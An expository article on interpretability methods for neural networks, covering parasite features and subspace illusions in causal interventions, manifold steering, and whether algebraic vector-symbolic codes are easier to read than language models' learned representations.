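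A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has both kinds of direction and each group of inputs is packed tightly enough along the separating one. Without tight packing, a swap within a group could accidentally change the output.

Rotations are safer, but they can still have the same problem. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify a small difference. In the example, a swap along the direction midway between g and n would move "man" only to (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". But if the gender neuron ranged from −3 to 3, the same kind of swap would move "man" from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would be "are".

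A researcher who compared the unedited model's outputs with the false algorithm's would notice the mistake in this example, because the model produces "is" after "woman" and the algorithm produces "are". The mistake is much harder to spot when the algorithm gives the right answers.

### Agreement and addition

Even without added inert neurons, real models have directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to a given output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched for parasites using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the whole vector, then applied a linear map to only two of its coordinates.

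They first tested whether gender could control the verb in Pythia 1B and found maps with strong effects. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best such map shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map shifted the odds about 12-fold, possibly because rotations can pick up parasites there too.

Nobody would believe that gender controls the verb, so that result is unlikely to mislead anyone. The addition experiment is more worrying because the algorithm it tests is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and it might do this by adding the ones, adding the tens and carrying a 1 if needed. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a swap copies "no carry" from the second sum to the first, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find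 the carry with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps found it, most clearly at layer 20.

This could easily have passed for a discovery, but three further checks count against it:

- The researchers trained new maps so that the same carry information would change the answer by n instead of by 10, for every n from 1 to 9. Accuracy was at least 96.6% each time.
- Removing the two dimensions that the original map used lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
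- In those two dimensions, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the subject's number in ordinary agreement, the same direction could do both.

The first check is the most convincing. No sensible method of addition carries a 7, so the maps would probably have succeeded whether or not the model stored a carry in those dimensions. The removal test is weaker, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. These checks don't rule out a carry variable, because the model could store one non-linearly.

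The definition of a parasite also requires the two directions to be causally independent, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues say is hard to define for a neural network. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry and an increase of ten are supposed to be related, so identifying a parasite in that case depends entirely on the checks.

### The earlier subspace illusion

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2024, which they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise it, the illusion also needs two directions. The inputs differ along the first, but it doesn't affect the output. The second would change the output, but it is dormant, meaning the inputs don't differ along it.

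Suppose two inputs have the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second entry, so the difference between them doesn't affect the output. Replacing the first vector's component along the direction (1, 1) with the second vector's component gives (0, 1). This swap changes the output because the second entry, which was 0 for both inputs, is now 1. Makelov and colleagues concluded that such a swap doesn't reveal how the network works.

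Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an edit can use a direction that later layers ignore without being misleading. A network's real representation of a feature may lie partly along such a direction, since nothing forces it to be at right angles to all of them. They also argued that some of the illusions may result from how the researchers evaluated the edits, and that whether an edit counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation.

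The reply is reasonable for a single feature, but it doesn't justify linking gender to verb number. A parasite feature doesn't require a direction that the model ignores. The model may use gender elsewhere, for example to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the number direction in ordinary sentences. The mistake is to treat gender and number as one variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore regard the earlier illusion as a special case of a parasite feature.

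### Testing on new inputs

Testing a map on inputs that share little with its training data can reveal whether the map stores the answers itself. In the experiments with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained model, non-linear maps still reached 100% accuracy, and linear maps were reasonably accurate.

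This is good evidence that the trained model represents the pattern in a way that doesn't depend on particular names. But the same test doesn't detect parasites, because a direction that separates inputs by gender or topic also works for new words. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a review control the model's sentiment label. Copying the topic from a sentence about food to one about entertainment was meant to make "negative" more likely, even if both sentences were full of praise. When tested on nouns and adjectives that the map had never seen, the swaps still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other.

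Simpler maps also help because they can memorise fewer answers, but a linear map on two coordinates was still enough to make a carry appear to add 7. A more direct check is to try the same kind of map on a hypothesis known to be false. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the plausible hypothesis is little evidence for that hypothesis.

### Following the curve

Another approach is to limit where an edit can move the activation vector. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activation vectors in layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through the averages. For weekdays, the curve is a loop. The model's output probabilities also form a loop, because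 the model gives some of the leftover probability to neighbouring days.

The usual way to change a model's answer from Monday to Thursday is to move the activation vector in a straight line. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of that line would be only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, where no real question produces a vector. In the experiments, moving the vector this way tended to make the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. When the researchers moved the vector along the curve instead, the answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday.

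They did the same for months, letters and ages. For each path, they measured how far the outputs were from those the model produces naturally. They also ran the test in reverse. They started with a smooth sequence of natural outputs, searched for activation vectors that would produce it, and measured how closely those vectors followed the activation curve.

| Task | Straight line: distance from natural outputs | Along the curve: distance from natural outputs | Straight line: match to the curve (R²) | Reverse search: match to the curve (R²) |
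|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On average, following the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones. The reverse search is useful evidence because it targeted a set of outputs rather than the activation curve. But the researchers confined the search to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, and the match was only moderate for ages.

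The method also works for surfaces. The researchers gave a model long sequences of words from a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, with an arbitrary word assigned to each square. The model's activation vectors came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along one side of the sheet changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other side did the reverse.

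Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting the curve to natural activations helps rule out the maps that match any network to any algorithm. This is plausible because those maps depend on sending swapped vectors wherever they will produce the right output, and a curve fitted without using the outputs leaves much less freedom to do that.

Keeping edits among natural vectors is a weaker defence against parasites. In the gender example, the edited vector for "man" was exactly the natural vector for "women", so a rule that only required edits to end at a natural vector would allow it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues make the same point about real models, where an edited vector may fall in a region that contains the model's vectors for other inputs. Requiring edits to follow a curve fitted to one known concept is stricter, but researchers have to know the concept first. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted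 their curves using the known order of the days or ages, and they say it is unclear how to do this for something like flattery, which has no obvious order and shows up across whole answers instead of in the next word.

The experiments also changed only the answer, not an intermediate variable such as the carry in a sum, where it is hardest to tell whether a representation is really part of the computation.

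## Are algebraic codes easier to interpret than learned ones?

The designer of an algebraic code knows its vectors and operations, while anyone editing a learned code must start by guessing what it contains. How much easier this makes the algebraic code to interpret depends on what a researcher wants to read from it and on what produces its vectors.

### Statements as well as concepts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpreting a system requires identifying propositions, which are statements that can be true or false, and the system's attitude to each one. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake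 as a goal.

Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record these attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning the game, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. To avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers extends the idea to anything with models or goals, including a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

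For a scene with a green square and a blue circle, such a log should contain "the square is green" and "the circle is blue". A list of the four properties would be the same if the colours were swapped.

### One record in two codes

An algebraic code with random sign vectors of 1,000 entries can store the scene as

s = green × square + blue × circle

Multiplying s by the vector for square gives the square's colour, green, plus a noise term, square × blue × circle. When this result is compared with each colour in a codebook, green scores 1,000, give or take about 32, and every other colour scores 0, give or take about 45.

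A reader who doesn't know which shapes are present can compare s with every pair instead. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 pairs, and only the two correct ones score near 1,000. Subtracting those two from s leaves exactly zero, so the reader also knows that nothing else is in the vector.

After giving a language model the sentence "the square is green and the circle is blue", a researcher would have to find the vectors that encode the shapes and colours, estimate their binding tags, and swap the tags on "green" and "blue" to see whether the model's output now describes the square as blue.

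Feng and colleagues extended this in 2024 by turning the tags into statements. As Chalmers describes it, one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name and country are bound together. The output is a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". The same design could in principle produce "the square is green".

Chalmers considers this promising but "highly regimented", since the researchers choose the categories and the relation between them. Matching tags may also leave out part of a statement. In "the square is not green", the tags for "square" and "green" might still match, and a probe that only compared tags would then report that the square is green.

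### Five criteria

| Criterion | Algebraic code | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Are the atoms known? | Yes, the codebook lists them | Researchers propose them or learn a dictionary, which varies between runs |
| Are the operations known? | Yes, the designer chose them | The arithmetic is known, but its effect on features is not |
| Can the error be calculated? | Yes, from the length of the vector and the number of items | Researchers have to measure it, and it may change on new kinds of text |
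| Is the list of contents complete? | It can be, if a reader can test every combination | No, the unexplained part could be noise or content |
| Can the reading be checked? | Yes, by rebuilding the vector and subtracting | Partly, by changing the vector and observing the output |

The algebraic column assumes that the reader has the codebook and knows how the designer built the vector.

The atoms of algebraic and learned codes differ less than they appear to. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, with 34 million entries, of which about 100 are active at a time. Just under half of the entries seem to be interpretable, although Claude interpreted them. Running such an autoencoder while the model works would produce a log of concepts, with many gaps and some doubtful names.

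The two kinds of code differ more in how they bind properties to objects. A thousand objects and a thousand properties make a million possible statements of the form "this object has that property", and there are far more longer statements, so a dictionary can't list them all. A reader needs an operation that works for any pair, including pairs nobody has stored before, and an algebraic code has one. In a transformer, a reader has to understand the tags, the attention heads that compare them and any other route the model takes to the answer.

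Algebraic binding also works in both directions. Multiplying s by green returns square, so replacing green × square with red × square changes the answers to both "what colour is the square?" and "which shape is red?". Learned associations can be one-sided. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited the language model GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". The comparison is loose, because this edit changed the model's weights and not an activation vector, but it shows that an edit can change a model's answer to one question without changing its answer to another about the same fact.

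### What makes a vector mean "green"?

The codebook gives each vector a name, but the vector for green is only a random list of signs. According to Chalmers, most philosophical theories of what an internal state represents rely on *information* (what the state correlates with) and *use* (what the state leads the system to do). In a worked example on paper, the designer can declare that a vector means green, but in a system that processes images or text, an encoder determines when that vector enters the sum.

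Unbinding shows which vectors the encoder produced, but not why it produced them. If the encoder is a trained network, it may produce the vector for green whenever the input contains grass. Unbinding would then return "green" with a high score even if the grass was brown.

### An algebraic code with a learned encoder

Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. Raven's matrices are puzzles that show a 3 × 3 grid of panels with the last one missing. The solver must work out the rule behind the panels and choose the missing one from eight candidates.

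The system has a trained part for perception and a fixed part for reasoning. An object can have one of five types, six sizes, ten colours and 22 positions, which makes 6,600 possible objects. Each object's vector is the product of four random vectors of 1s and −1s, one for each attribute. An image network learns to turn each panel into 512 numbers that resemble the combined vectors of the objects in it. Comparing this output with all 6,600 object vectors gives the probability of each attribute value.

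The reasoning part uses a different algebraic code, which represents the number v as a random vector bound to itself v times. Binding the vectors for 2 and 3 therefore gives the vector for 5. One operation can then check whether the third panel in a row has as many objects as the first two together, even if the numbers are uncertain. For 2,000 puzzles whose panels each hold up to nine objects, the reasoning took 63 minutes. An exhaustive symbolic search took 10.7 days and was only slightly more accurate.

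The whole system solved 88.1% of puzzles in a version of the test whose answer choices don't give away the solution. Its errors were probably mostly in the learned part. On the nine-object puzzles, the reasoning part was 96.9% accurate when the researchers supplied the true attributes, but the complete system, which started from images, solved only 54.3%. Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024) report this comparison in a follow-up, *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*.

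The image network also failed on single objects whose combination of attributes was missing from its training data. A likely reason is that the code makes the vector for green × square nearly perpendicular to those for green × circle and blue × square, so learning to produce those two does little to help the network produce the first. This separation keeps stored objects from being confused, but it also prevents generalisation, much as in a local code. An encoding that partly added the attribute vectors instead of only multiplying them raised accuracy on new combinations to as much as 72%.

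The first system also needed its designers to write every rule in advance. The follow-up learns the rules, but each rule must bind up to three panels together and then unbind up to three more. Training chooses which panel goes in each place. One learned rule binds y × x × x and then unbinds x, where x and y are the first two panels of the last row. This cancels one x and leaves y × x, the rule for addition.

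This is a good example of a learned component that people can read. On puzzles with one object per panel, it was also at least 98.8% accurate for every combination of attribute and rule that the researchers had left out of training. GPT-3, an early language model, scored between 66% and 95% on the same combinations. But the system received the attributes as labels, so it didn't have to recognize them in images. It also struggled with puzzles about the positions of several objects, because its fixed form can't express their logical rules.

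### The Hyperdimensional Probe

An algebraic code can also serve as the output of a probe. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained networks to translate a language model's activations into sign vectors with 4,096 entries. Their main inputs were analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", where the missing word is "peso". The method has four steps:

1. Take the final token's activation vectors from the second half of the layers, sort them into five groups of similar vectors, and add up the groups' averages.
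2. Train a non-linear network with 55 to 71 million parameters to turn this sum into denmark × krone + mexico × peso.
3. Apply the trained network to a new text and multiply its output by a word from that text, such as mexico.
4. Compare the result with a codebook of 2,996 concepts and accept the best match if its cosine is above 0.1.

The researchers tested the probe on the same word pairs but changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". On average across six language models, the probe ranked the missing word first 83% of the time, while the models predicted it as the next token only 35% of the time. The probe found no concepts in 89.5% of arithmetic analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", averaged over two models.

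The high score could come from the models, the probe or both. "Peso" isn't in the input, but the probe was trained on data that pairs "Mexico" with "peso". It could therefore detect Mexico and the topic of currencies in the activations, then output "peso" based on its own weights. It has over 55 million parameters, more than enough to memorise pairs from a vocabulary of 2,996.

In two controls run by Bronzini and colleagues, accuracy fell to 8% when they shuffled the activations and to 10% when they unbound concepts unrelated to the text. These results show that the probe depends on its input, but a probe that had memorised the pairs would also score poorly on both controls. A better test would be to train a new probe on random pairs such as Mexico and "tulip", as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, or to test the probe on pairs left out of training.

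The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure how well their precautions work. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word that goes with the right country but answers a different question, such as "Canberra" when the analogy is about languages. They attribute these errors to memorised pairs. But a memorised pair that fits the question counts as a success, so memorisation could be much more common than 2%.

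The doubt affects the most interesting result. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the study, ranked the missing word first in only 8% of cases, mostly because it predicted a space instead. In about half the cases the word wasn't among its top five predictions, yet the probe still found it in 70% of these. Either the model encoded the word without predicting it, or the probe supplied the word itself.

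The researchers trained the probe to produce sums of bound pairs, so its output would have that form whether or not the language model binds words in a similar way. Unbinding is a reliable way to read the probe's output, but it doesn't show how the model stores the same information.

For ordinary questions, Bronzini and colleagues had no ready-made pairs, so they left binding out and encoded "What was the name of the ship that Napoleon" as name + ship + napoleon. The probe then returns the kind of list that Chalmers considers insufficient. Such a list could still be useful. When Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly, the concepts in its activations moved further from the question than they did on average. The researchers suggest that the model was losing track of the question, but the evidence is only a correlation.

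The main version of the probe also works in only one direction, so nobody can edit its output and return it to the model. In preliminary experiments, attempts to switch the language of the model's text with a two-way version succeeded 20% to 96% of the time, depending on the language pair. Language is a single property, though, so these experiments don't test binding.

The tensor product fits by McCoy and colleagues are a better test of whether a model's own code is algebraic, because the model itself has to use the formula's output.

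### Should networks have binding built in?

The experiments with Raven's matrices provide the best evidence for explicit binding. Binding made the reasoning fast and readable, and the learned rules worked for new combinations of rule and attribute. Dhayalkar proposes adding similar parts to transformers, including attention heads with explicit binding and unbinding operations, memory layers that use an algebraic code, and training objectives that keep roles and fillers separate. Dhayalkar hopes these changes would help models reason more reliably, for example by giving consistent answers to related questions.

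These are proposals without experiments. A transformer with binding heads would still have ordinary layers, and it might learn to store the bindings there instead. Researchers could then read the new heads easily but would learn little about the model from them.

Training already produces something like binding, which is the argument against building it in. McCoy and colleagues found role–filler structure in three kinds of small network and seven language models, none of which had it built in. Some of the roles in GPT-OSS also seem to be more than positions in the text. When the researchers edited sentences according to their grammatical structure, the model usually responded as intended, but edits that followed only word order mostly failed. Learned binding doesn't require anyone to know the right atoms and roles beforehand, but someone has to discover them afterwards.

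Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that advanced neural networks learn from the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. A network may therefore get the structure that a designer would build into an algebraic code from its training data, rather than developing it unaided.

Griffiths and colleagues rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process it uses to solve it. To explain how birds fly, for example, one can describe the aerodynamics of lift or the workings of feathers and muscles. In their view, symbolic systems describe the problem, while neural networks may give a better account of the process, which only approximates the symbolic solution.

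Their main argument is that behaviour can no longer show what kind of process produces it. People once took the ability to produce new combinations as a sign of symbols in the mind, but neural networks can do this too. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks still aren't perfectly systematic, and a change in spelling or capitalisation can alter their answers. But people aren't perfectly systematic either, and knowledge about the world interferes with logical judgements in both people and language models.

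The algebra specifies exactly what a model must do with the green square and the blue circle: keep each colour with its shape, and return either one when given the other. A model that always answers correctly has solved that problem, but it might have used tags, pointers or a code that nobody has thought of. Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks implement symbolic systems internally, and call for work on the mechanisms to find out.

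McCoy, who worked on both this paper and the tensor product fits, takes a position in between, based on how closely the algebra matched the networks' own codes. McCoy and colleagues accept that the departures from the algebra could be noise, but think they more likely help a network combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of language.
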